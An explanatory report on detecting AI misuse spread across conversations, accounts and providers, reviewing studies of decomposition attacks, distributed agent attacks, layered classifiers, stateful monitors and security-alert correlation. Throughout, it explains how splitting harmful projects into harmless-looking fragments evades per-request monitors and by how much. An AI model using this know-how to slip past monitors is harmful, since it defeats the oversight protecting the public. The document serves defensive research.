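# Detecting AI misuse that is spread over many sessions and accounts

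## Harmful projects spread over many conversations and accounts

Companies that run AI models try to prevent their use for fraud, computer break-ins, weapons and other harm. They train the models to refuse harmful requests and run separate programs, called monitors, that flag or block traffic that looks dangerous. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that most services judge only the current request. A person who wants help with a harmful project can therefore split it into requests that harmless users also make, then combine the answers elsewhere. To detect such a project, a company has to recognize that requests sent weeks apart, perhaps from different accounts, belong to the same project.

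A provider is a company that runs a model and serves it to users, directly or through other firms. A session is one conversation, or one run of an AI agent, that starts without memory of earlier ones. An account is the login or API key under which the provider records requests, and an operator is the person or group behind one or more accounts. A fragment is a request and its answer that look harmless alone but serve a larger project. A campaign is all the fragments that serve one harmful project. A stateless monitor judges each request or session by itself, while a stateful monitor keeps information from earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones.

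Suppose a fraud project needs a web page, hosting for the page, the text of an email, and code to send the email, which are the same things a bakery might need to announce its opening. The project's operator uses one account to ask a model for the page in week one, a second account for the email text in week three, a third for the mailing code in week four, and the first account again for the hosting in week six.

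Splitting a harmful project into separate requests can lead a model to supply more of it. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested three ways of giving nine models the pieces of two harmful projects, one of them phishing (fraud that tricks people into giving up passwords). They counted a run as a success if it met at least half of a checklist for the finished product. The success rate was 18.7% when all the pieces were in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each piece went to a fresh agent. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise.

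The effect is starker for models that refuse the undivided request almost every time. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote fifty hard biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of them when asked directly, but 42% of the smaller questions that an attacking program split them into. For GPT-5 the figures were about 1% and 48%. The researchers call this kind of misuse common in practice, citing cases from providers' threat reports but giving no count.

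### What a provider can see

A provider holds the text of each request and answer, the account, the time, and often other data such as a payment card, device, or network address. A linking key is anything the provider uses to decide that two events belong together, which can include similar content.

A service cannot observe where its answers go, so Sun and colleagues distinguish a linkable group from an access coalition. A linkable group is the set of requests that the service can tie together under its own rules. An access coalition is a party that can put all the answers it receives into one store. An operator may control several linkable groups, and a linkable group may include requests from unrelated people.

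Suppose that the requests for the page, the email text and the mailing code arrive from three accounts that the provider cannot connect. They could come from a single operator who collects all three answers, or from three strangers who each keep their own. The traffic is identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the traffic must respond the same way to both. Refusing could turn away three innocent people, and answering could help a fraud. Scores and summaries that the provider calculates from the traffic cannot distinguish the two cases, because they add no new information. Evidence from outside the traffic, such as a verified identity or a record of permission, can distinguish them. This is a worst case, and Sun and colleagues accept that real operators may leave statistical traces that a detector can use, through repeated accounts, similar requests or timing.

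### Four kinds of spread

An operator can spread a harmful project over the turns of one conversation, several sessions of one user, several accounts, or several providers. Each makes detection harder in a different way.

When an operator splits a harmful project into several requests within one conversation, the defender loses only the ability to identify it from a single message. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, formally define this as splitting a harmful aim *h* into requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together accomplish *h*, although none does so individually. The harmful projects in their test set have between three and thirteen such requests, with a median of seven. Each project's requests are in one record, in order, so a monitor can read them all.

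When the operator opens a new session for each fragment, the fragments no longer share a record. The account still links the sessions, but *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the defender must first solve a retrieval problem, finding which past requests bear on the current one, and only then judge whether the collection is harmful. A user with two years of history may have thousands of past requests to search.

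Spreading a project over several accounts removes the most convenient way to link its sessions, which is by user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a coordinating program gave narrow pieces of a hacking task to agents in separate contexts, which stood for separate accounts. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught essentially every attack that an operator had split within one conversation, but only 20% of the distributed ones. Because that monitor read one context at a time, the drop measures the effect of losing shared context, and not the further effect that separate accounts would have on a detector that links sessions by user. Attackers have used this method in practice, including in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

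When a project uses several providers, part of the record is missing. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model and the easy but harmful part to a weaker one. On a task of producing deliberately vulnerable code, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. The strong model never produced a harmful answer, so its provider had no harmful output to detect. The weaker model had openly available weights, so an operator can run it privately, and then no provider has a log of the harmful part. If the operator of the fraud project gets the email text this way, the provider can recover at most three of the four fragments.

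### Jailbreaks, bulk abuse and ordinary projects

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a prohibited answer out of a model by circumventing its refusals. If it succeeds, at least one answer is harmful in itself, and a good enough monitor could detect that answer without any other information about the user. In a split project, as Sun and colleagues point out, every individual answer may be permissible. Better classification of single requests is therefore not enough to detect such a project.

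Bulk abuse, such as spam or distillation, may also involve many accounts, but it leaves different evidence. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that spread such traffic over "sprawling networks of fraudulent accounts". When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, the developer MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A provider can look for surges like that, but the fraud project consists of only four requests in six weeks, too few to cause one. Security teams call an attack low-and-slow when the attacker keeps it small and spreads it over time so that activity never crosses an alarm threshold.

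An ordinary long project is much harder to tell apart from a harmful campaign. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who builds a robot and asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. As in a harmful campaign, the questions cover different subjects and arrive in different sessions, but the answers all serve one project. A detector that correctly links such requests therefore still has to determine what they are for.

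### Measuring a detector

Suppose ten of a provider's 1,000 users each run one harmful campaign and the other 990 do nothing wrong. A detector flags 28 users, of whom eight run campaigns and 20 are harmless.

- Recall is the share of real campaigns that the detector catches: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless users, sessions or requests that it flags: here 20 out of 990 users, or about 2%.
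- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 8 out of 28, or about 29%.

Precision falls as campaigns become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in real traffic and common in benchmarks, so they report recall at a fixed false positive rate, capped at 10%. A live service could hardly tolerate that many false alarms. Sun and colleagues set far stricter limits, allowing a defence to block at most 1% of harmless requests that resemble fragments and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

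The effect of a false positive rate depends greatly on whether it is measured per user or per request. A rate of 2% per user means one harmless person in fifty is flagged. At 2% per request, a harmless person who sends fifty requests a day will average one flag a day.

Recall doesn't measure how early a monitor catches a campaign. In Brown and colleagues' 2026 study, a campaign counts as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. By that rule, a provider that refuses the hosting request in week six has caught the fraud project, even though the operator already has the page, the email text and the mailing code. The study therefore also reports how many steps an attacker completes before detection.

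A detector with high precision can still have poor recall. Isak and Dressman used 336 scenarios, deliberately balanced between harmful and harmless material, to test a detector that judged each session separately. Its precision was 96.2%, so nearly all its flags were correct, but its recall was 44.6%, so it missed more than half of the attacks. Precision would be lower in live traffic, where harmless use vastly outnumbers misuse.

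Many of the detectors that search for related requests depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but in a simplified example with two, "make a sign-in page" might be (0.9, 0.1), "build a login form" (0.8, 0.2) and "rent a web server" (0.1, 0.9). Cosine similarity, a standard measure that reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction, is 0.99 for the first two texts and 0.22 for the first and third. A detector that groups requests by this measure would put together two people who each want a login page, but separate the page from the hosting used in the same fraud. Liao and colleagues trained an embedding model to address this problem.

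### Hard cases

A student spends a term studying chemistry with a model's help. The account holds a hundred questions about reactions, quantities and safety, some of which would also interest a person making something dangerous. Joining them shows a subject and, very likely, the order of a syllabus, but no intent to harm. Isak and Dressman argue that a piece of chemistry knowledge becomes incriminating only alongside the right complements, so a student who never asks for those does not complete the set. A detector with a low threshold could still flag the incomplete set. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company aims to allow neutral questions about violence for educational reasons, and that its human reviewers consider a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. That longer record would probably help the student.

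Suppose a client hires five staff from a security firm to attack the client's own network, and they share the work across five accounts. A provider that links the accounts will correctly find a coordinated attempt to break into a named organisation. The attempt is legitimate because the client has consented, but the consent is in a contract the provider has not read. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security work, and describes a reviewed access programme whose approvals apply to a particular person or service, organisation, project and model. Such approvals give the provider evidence that it cannot get from traffic. However, they govern only access to the model and leave the limits of each engagement to the customer.

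Joining conversations by account causes the opposite error when the account belongs to a reseller, because it combines requests from unrelated people. Thousands of people use the model through that one account. If one asks for a web page, another for the text of an email and a third for mailing code, a provider that combines these requests will mistake them for one fraud. The usual remedy is to give each end user an identifier. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the documentation of a service that passes requests on to several providers, says that these identifiers link each request to an end user without revealing who that person is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends using a hash, a scrambled code that the customer computes from a username or email address. OpenAI does not require these identifiers, but a customer that omits them risks having its whole organisation suspended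 when one user's cybersecurity requests look suspicious. The scheme also relies on the reseller being honest. If the person behind a harmful project runs the reselling firm, they can issue as many identifiers as the project needs.

Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark introduces the problem with the Las Vegas explosion of 1 January 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of fireworks and fuel outside the Trump International Hotel. The truck exploded, injuring seven bystanders. He had asked ChatGPT about exploding targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, reports that he also asked about phones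 that can be activated without personal information. OpenAI told ABC News that ChatGPT had responded with publicly available information and warned against harmful or illegal activities (*Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack*, 2025).

These separate factual questions served one harmful project, so they fit the definition of a campaign, but they are a poor example of slow or distributed misuse. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reports that Livelsberger asked them over one hour, and none of these sources mentions a second account. A monitor that kept an hour of history could have linked the questions.

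Livelsberger's questions, read together, would probably have justified a human review, but they would not have revealed his plan. Exploding targets and fireworks have lawful uses, and a hobbyist might ask about both. Questions about explosives are harder to explain when the same person also asks about avoiding identification. But none of the reported questions named a place to attack, and KOAA's *Investigators*, an account of the police briefing, reports that on 31 December he was still writing about the Grand Canyon as his target. He also had no criminal record that would have made a flag more serious. There was little time to act, since he put questions to ChatGPT five days before the explosion and, by KOAA's timeline, bought firearms that same day and the exploding targets the day after.

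An OpenAI investigator looked for his conversations only after the police had named him. The Star reports that later that year the company set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, where an automated system raises an alert when a user's conversations seem to be getting more frightening. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the newspaper that conversations reveal much more than search queries. He said false positives still occur because some people are writing fiction and some researchers invent credible threats to see how a chatbot will respond.

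## Monitors that see one conversation or a short history

Having a large model study every request would cost a provider about as much as answering the requests. The provider can avoid most of this cost by monitoring in stages. A cheap monitor scores every request for how dangerous it looks, and a stronger, more expensive one judges only the requests that score above a threshold. The cheap monitor can raise many false alarms without troubling users, because requests with high scores are sent to the stronger monitor rather than refused.

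### Screening every exchange

Anthropic built such a system to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described an early version in which one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer. In later tests, attackers got past this design with prompts and answers that looked harmless when read separately. Because of this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) built a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

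Their final design uses a linear probe as its first stage. While a model writes an answer, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum to an estimated probability of harm between 0 and 1. The formula is *p* = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*), where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* the constant, and σ the function that converts the sum. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters.

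A single unusual token can produce an extreme score, so the system averages the probe's output over recent tokens. When the average crosses a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task reads and scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran this design in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. The table compares the design with three earlier ones. A serious jailbreak here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight harmful test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

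| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The largest gain is in cost. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. Some of the refusals must be correct, so the false positive rate per request is probably a little below 0.05%. At one refusal in 2,000 requests, a person who sends fifty requests a day would be refused about once every forty days. Scientists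 may be refused more often, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

These figures do not measure how well the system detects split projects. The testers sought answers to questions that are harmful in themselves, and Anthropic trained the probe on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless as a whole. The training also teaches the probe to treat text as harmless until something harmful appears, which prevents premature refusals. An exchange that produces email text suitable for either a bakery or a fraud is harmless by this standard, so a well-trained probe gives it a low score and the system never passes it to the stronger classifier.

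Small classifiers that run outside the main model have similar trouble. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports that they missed more harmful responses when attackers split up the request than when attackers used any other technique it compared. A classifier with 150 million parameters caught roughly half of these responses, and one with 400 million caught nearly 90%. Unlike these attacks, a campaign made up of harmless answers would give the classifiers no harmful response to find. The paper recommends such classifiers as first-line filters because they read a fixed piece of text rather than the whole conversation.

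### Reading the conversation as it grows

Requests that each look harmless may look harmful together. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, gave a small language model carefully written instructions to read each new request with all the earlier ones. If the operator of the fraud project had made all four requests in one conversation, this monitor would have judged the page alone, then the page with the email text, then both with the mailing code, then all four.

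The researchers tested the method on DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks they assembled that covers work for AI agents, image generation and question answering. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking steps. The split versions had an average attack success rate of 87% against GPT-4o. The sequential monitor reached a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed both Llama Guard 4, a classifier that Meta trained to recognize unsafe content, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, while cutting cost by 90% and response time by 50%. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many random tasks and used automated attempts to defeat it. They conclude that guarding against such attacks is "surprisingly easy".

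In each harmful sequence, a label marks the step at which the harm becomes achievable. As Pramod and colleagues point out, the monitor gets credit for an alarm at that step or any earlier one, so an alarm on the first request counts as a success even if that request gave no reason for suspicion.

The result also assumes that all the fragments arrive in order, in one stream that the monitor can read from the beginning. Sun and colleagues observe that such monitors have done well when they could see the whole history from which an attacker combines answers. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a detector for traffic that a provider cannot trace to individuals, notes that a new session or identity in effect resets the monitor's memory. In the fraud project, which uses three accounts over six weeks, a monitor that starts afresh with each session would read only one request at a time.

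Losing the shared history also delays detection. In Brown and colleagues' 2026 study, the standard monitor on average caught an attack split within one conversation while the attacker was still gaining access to the target. An attacker using a distributed attack could complete nearly the whole break-in before the monitor raised an alarm.

Even within one conversation, detection depends heavily on how the monitor combines the requests. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a monitor that scored each turn and raised an alarm when the running total passed a threshold. They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations against six openly available models. The attack succeeded in 2,526 of them, and the monitor flagged 306 of those, a recall of 12.1%. It flagged 15.1% of the remaining conversations, so an alarm was slightly more likely when the attack had not succeeded.

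Pratap and colleagues compare their 12.1% with the 93% from the original study, but they did not repeat the same experiment. They chose the running total themselves, and half of their records come from a scorer that only looks for keywords. Conversations without a successful attack may also include failed attempts, so 15.1% is not a false positive rate for ordinary users. The low recall still shows a limit of adding up scores, because the total stays low when every turn looks harmless. A monitor that reads the turns together can detect a connection between them that the individual scores don't capture.

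### Separating fragments from ordinary questions

*Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* (Brown et al., 2025) sets a harder task, in which a classifier sees one small question at a time and has to label it harmful or harmless. An attacking program produced the harmful examples by splitting the refused biology questions into smaller ones. The harmless examples were derived in the same way from an existing biology test whose questions models almost always answer.

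The results are reported as AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, a detector might give two harmful requests scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first harmful request outscores four of the harmless ones and the second outscores two, so the harmful request scores higher in 6 of the 10 possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.60. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUC does not depend on how common misuse is, so a detector with a high AUC can still have poor precision when misuse is rare.

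Llama Guard 3, an older Meta classifier with 8 billion parameters, reached an AUC of 0.60 on the fragments, barely above chance, and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After Brown and colleagues trained it on a fifth of the examples, its AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks but only to 0.76 for fragments. The test favoured the defender, because the same attacking program produced both the training examples and the rest.

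A low score is to be expected if the fragments really are harmless to read. Their label depends on the question they came from, and the text may hold little trace of that question. Brown and colleagues mapped the activations of another model, Llama 3 8B, and found that jailbreak prompts lay near questions that models refuse, while fragments lay mostly near questions that models answer. Splitting a question into more pieces made the pieces look even more harmless. Brown and colleagues did not test a probe, but a probe reads activations of this kind and would probably also have difficulty distinguishing fragments from harmless questions.

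### Two ways to remember a user

A provider that can link a user's sessions can assess the user instead of each request separately. The simplest memory is a rolling window, which shows the judge the user's most recent requests, whichever session they came from. In the benchmark, the window holds fewer than 100 requests because the judge can read only a limited amount of text at once.

The window works well when about half of a user's requests are harmful. It fails under dilution, when harmless activity weakens a suspicious signal, because new harmless requests push older fragments out of the window. If one request in 100 is a fragment, a window of 30 requests contains 0.3 fragments on average. Most windows the judge reads will therefore contain no fragments, and few will contain two or more.

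Brown and colleagues instead use a buffer of the 30 most suspicious requests in the user's whole history. A classifier scores each request as it arrives, and a new request enters a full buffer only if it scores higher than one already there. A judge then reads the 30 requests, starting with the most suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the provider denies the user's later requests. The method adds fairly little overhead, since it stores little text and adds one call to the judge.

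The researchers tested the buffer on histories of 10 to 400 requests. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Stronger models seem to make better use of the collected requests.

The buffer works only if fragments tend to outscore harmless requests, and a scorer with an AUC of 0.76 may not separate the two well enough. On average, 24% of harmless requests score higher than a given fragment. In a history of four fragments and 396 harmless requests as hard to judge as those in the benchmark, about 95 harmless requests would outrank an average fragment, and the buffer has only 30 places. Some fragments score high enough to get in, but there may be too few for the judge to recognize the project. A real user's history would probably be easier, since most people also ask about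 things that look nothing like hazardous biology.

At 90% recall, more than four in five of the buffer's flags were wrong at every level of dilution tested. Its precision was 19% when one request in ten was harmful and 13% when one in 100 was, then fluctuated between 14% and 18% as the harmful share fell to one in 4,000. The precision of a detector that judged each request separately fell from 16% to almost zero over the whole range. This comparison may overstate the buffer's advantage, because the buffer flags users and the other detector flags requests. Dilution makes harmful requests rarer, which lowers the precision of any detector that flags requests, but it doesn't necessarily make harmful users rarer. Brown and colleagues report that dilution could still raise false positives significantly for every classifier they tried.

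Both memories carry over to a new session but not to a new account. The researchers argue that changing accounts requires effort and additional payment methods from an operator, and may leave traces that a provider can detect.

### Tests with newer models

Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3 date from 2024 and are old and small by current standards. A newer classifier can do much better on the same conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested two classifiers on 750 attacks written by people, in which the user escalates gradually, and 222 ordinary conversations of the same length. A version of Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.695. Qwen3Guard, a more recent classifier from Alibaba, reached 0.997 with 0.6 billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference.

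Both classifiers had scored about 1.0 on artificial conversations, which hid the difference between them. The human-written test has a weakness too, since its attacks and ordinary conversations come from separate collections and a classifier may partly be recognizing their style. Mishra and colleagues found that every gradual attack in the original version of the attack collection had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one, so a program that only counted turns would have achieved a perfect AUC. They therefore matched the lengths. An escalating attack may also become openly harmful by its last turn, unlike the biology fragments.

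Pramod and colleagues tested current models on the agent tasks from DecomposedHarm. The 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of each conversation and then served as a monitor. Its AUC was 0.90 when it read only the agent's current message and 0.96 when it read the whole conversation. With false positives capped at 10% of harmless conversations, reading the whole conversation raised recall from 78% to 96%. A Qwen3.5 model with only 2 billion parameters, from a different model family, still had an AUC of at least 0.90 when it read the whole conversation.

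This supports the claim that a cheap monitor is enough when everything arrives in one stream. It also suggests that DecomposedHarm is a fairly easy test, because a monitor without memory already does well on it. In one task, the agent emails a company's employees to collect their passwords, and a monitor can recognize that step without knowing the rest. A factual question about biology contains no such clue. The two benchmarks also differ in the models tested and the amount of harmless traffic, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap between 0.60 and 0.90 comes from the fragments themselves.

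The newer monitors were less good at raising an alarm at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the project. Gemma 4, given the whole conversation, raised a well-timed alarm in 17% of harmful conversations. The best design, in which one model picked out relevant quotations and a second then judged them, did so in 50%.

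Almost all the badly timed alarms were early. Many came on the user's request just before the agent's first harmful reply, which a provider would hardly consider a mistake. Others came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one of 21 cases the researchers examined, the conversation had contained nothing harmful up to that point. An early alarm leaves more time to stop a campaign, but a provider that acts on so little evidence will also stop harmless users who begin the same way.

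Neither of these newer studies tests a long history in which nearly every request is harmless, the condition under which the rolling window failed. Brown and colleagues assumed in their 2025 benchmark that the judge could read about 32,000 tokens. Current models can read far more, so a provider could use a longer window. But the amount of reading grows quickly if the monitor rereads the whole history whenever a request arrives. For *N* requests of similar length, it reads *N*(*N* + 1)/2 requests in total, counting repeats. That is 28 for a project of seven requests and 80,200 for a user with 400, whereas a monitor that reads each request once would read 400 for the same user. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is smaller in practice, partly because a monitor need not run after every message.

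A longer history may not improve detection much either. Six people spent two months red-teaming the monitor from Brown and colleagues' 2026 study. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as a conversation grew to a few thousand tokens, but detection did not improve steadily as the same conversation grew beyond about 8,000 tokens.

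## How security teams join alerts into incidents, and what worked

Network security teams have faced a similar problem for more than twenty years. A break-in usually takes several steps, and each step may leave only a small trace in the records of a different machine. Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that looks for these traces and works out which belong to the same break-in.

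### From logs to an analyst's queue

The team's central tool is usually a SIEM (security information and event management system), software that collects an organisation's logs and alerts and searches them for related events. An alert is a record that a detector found an event suspicious. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners, 80% of whom used a SIEM, and interviewed 21 at seven centres. The interviews revealed much the same process everywhere:

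1. Computers, network equipment and detectors send their logs and alerts to the SIEM.
2. The SIEM converts them to a common format, so that programs can compare records from different sources.
3. It adds background information, such as the known weaknesses of each machine.
4. It compares the records with rules that analysts have written, and raises a new alert when a combination of events matches.
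5. An analyst investigates the alert and decides whether the threat is real.

In *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation*, Valeur, Vigna and colleagues built a system that joins alerts in ten stages. One stage merges reports of the same event from different detectors. Another checks whether an attack could have succeeded. For example, the Code Red worm cannot infect a Linux machine running the Apache web server, so an alert about that attempt should count for less. Later stages look for attacks with several steps and rank the results by their importance to the organisation.

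The main methods of joining alerts differ in what counts as a connection. Suppose a company's detectors issue five alerts in one week. A port is a numbered channel through which a machine offers a service, and a scan tries several ports to find which services are running.

| Alert | Time | Source | Target | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday scan | Monday 02:10 | Outside address A | File server | Scan of three ports |
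| Wednesday scan | Wednesday 03:40 | Outside address B | Mail server | Scan of the same three ports |
| Folder access | Thursday 01:15 | Outside address B | File server | Remote connection to a shared folder |
| Login change | Thursday 01:30 | Outside address B | File server | Change to a file that lists who can log in without a password |
| Company scan | Thursday 09:00 | The company's own scanner | File server | Scan of the same three ports |

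One intruder caused the first four alerts from two addresses on the same outside network. The company's security team caused the last one while checking its own machines for weaknesses.

### Alerts with similar details

Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, compare each new alert with the existing groups of alerts, one feature at a time. Each feature gets a similarity between 0 and 1. It also gets a weight, which expresses how strongly an analyst would expect the feature to match if the alerts were related. The overall similarity is the weighted average

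SIM(*X*, *Y*) = Σ *E*ⱼ · SIM(*X*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ) / Σ *E*ⱼ

where *X*ⱼ and *Y*ⱼ are the values of feature *j* in the group and the new alert, and *E*ⱼ is the weight. The new alert joins the most similar group if the average is above a threshold, and otherwise starts a group of its own.

In the example, the weights could be 0.8 for the source, 1 for the ports, 1 for the type of event, and only 0.2 for the target, because someone who scans a network moves from machine to machine. The Monday and Wednesday scans have the same ports and type, different targets, and neighbouring sources with an assumed similarity of 0.7. Their weighted average is (0.56 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.85. The company's own scan comes from an unrelated source but matches the Monday scan in everything else, which gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.73. With a threshold of 0.7, the program would therefore put the company's scan in the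 intruder's group. Valdes and Skinner prevent such mistakes by setting a minimum similarity for individual features. If the minimum for the source is 0.5, the program keeps the company's scan out of the group however well the other features match.

The group now lists both outside addresses and both servers. The folder access from address B against the file server therefore matches the group on both source and target, although no earlier alert contained that pair. Its type is different, so it joins only if the analysts have relaxed the requirement that types match. Valdes and Skinner relax it in a final pass that reconstructs attacks with several steps. Wrong merges can spread too, because a group that has absorbed an unrelated address will tend to take in that address's later alerts.

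In three weeks of live traffic in 2001, the method reduced 4,439 alerts to 604 groups. One group contained ten alerts about a low-and-slow scan that lasted nearly six days, came from two similar addresses and touched eleven machines, with only a few connections to each. The method could join these alerts because it can group alerts that are days apart. In a simulated attack lasting about 15 minutes, the system reduced more than 1,000 alerts to about sixty in its first pass and to fewer after that. These figures measure how much shorter the list became, but not how many groups were correct, since putting every alert into a single group would shorten the list even more.

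### Known sequences

An analyst can also write a rule that describes a whole attack in advance, such as a scan, a folder access and a login change against one machine, from one address, within a week. This rule would miss the example attack because address B never scanned the file server. If the analyst changes "one address" to "one network", the rule finds the Monday scan, the folder access and the login change, but not the Wednesday scan, which targeted another machine.

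Rules like this are easy to understand, and several practitioners told Alahmadi and colleagues that custom rules were a strength of their SIEM. But each rule finds only the sequence that someone thought of, and analysts have to write and keep adjusting the rules. The researchers concluded that analysts were usually better than the SIEM at connecting the patterns.

### Steps that make other steps possible

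Cuppens and Miège, in *Alert Correlation in a Cooperative Intrusion Detection Framework*, describe each kind of attack separately, by what must be true before it can succeed and what becomes true afterwards. Two of their examples correspond to alerts in the table:

- **Folder access.** The user must be able to reach the machine remotely, and the machine must be sharing the folder. Afterwards, the user can access the folder.
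- **Login change.** The user must already be able to access the folder. Afterwards, the user can log in to the machine.

The login change depends on the result of the folder access, so a program can join the two alerts if both involve the same user and folder. The analyst does not have to write out the whole sequence, because the program can derive it from the descriptions of the steps.

The descriptions also cover steps that only give an intruder knowledge. For example, a scan reveals which services a machine is running. If the rule for folder access also requires an active file-sharing service, the program can join the Monday scan to the folder access. It can't join the Wednesday scan, which gave information only about the mail server, or the company scan, which came too late to help with the access. The method shows how the attack progressed but misses the Wednesday scan, which the comparison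 of details found. Researchers have therefore combined the two methods.

A missing alert can break the chain. If no detector reports the folder access, the login change has no recorded cause. Cuppens and Miège ran 87 attack steps past two detectors, which together issued 325 alerts but missed 18 of the steps. Some later systems try to infer the steps that detectors miss. Duplicate alerts were also hard to merge in the same test. Cuppens and Miège's program sorted the 325 alerts into 101 clusters, but perfect grouping would have produced 69, one for each detected step. The test did not measure how well the program joined different steps.

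Much of the early evidence for these methods comes from artificial data. DARPA, a US defence research agency, sponsored several collections of staged attacks, including some from 2000 built around multistep attacks. Valeur and colleagues note that the background traffic in them was synthetic and that the test networks had no connection to the internet, where odd but harmless traffic is common. None of the collections they used listed which alerts belonged together, so they had to judge the groupings by hand. Data from a working Air Force network was more realistic, but as far as they knew it contained no successful attack. They also found that the value of each stage of their method depended heavily on the data. Good results on staged data show that a method can reconstruct an attack whose steps the detectors noticed, but they are weak evidence of its recall in ordinary traffic.

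### Points for each user or machine

Risk-based alerting adds points to a user or machine for each suspicious event, without working out how the events connect. The SIEM alerts an analyst when the total over some period crosses a threshold. Suppose a scan is worth 10 points, a folder access 30 and a login change 50, and the threshold is 80 points in seven days. The file server has 10 points after the Monday scan, 40 after the folder access and 90 after the login change, so the analyst gets an alert at 01:30 on Thursday, even though no single event reached the threshold.

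Harmless activity also adds points. If the company's scanner checked the file server every day, it would add 70 points a week, and one employee opening the shared folder would bring the total to 100. The team could exclude the scanner or count each type of event only once.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues tried a similar score on real data from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. They ranked the types of alert from most common to rarest, then scored each machine each day by adding up the ranks of the different types it had triggered, so a rare combination produced a high score. In all three successful attacks that they could check this way, the attacked machines stood out from the others. This is encouraging, especially as one of the attacks had triggered only a single alert. However, three attacks are too few to estimate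 recall, and the researchers did not set a threshold from which to calculate a false positive rate.

### Too many alerts

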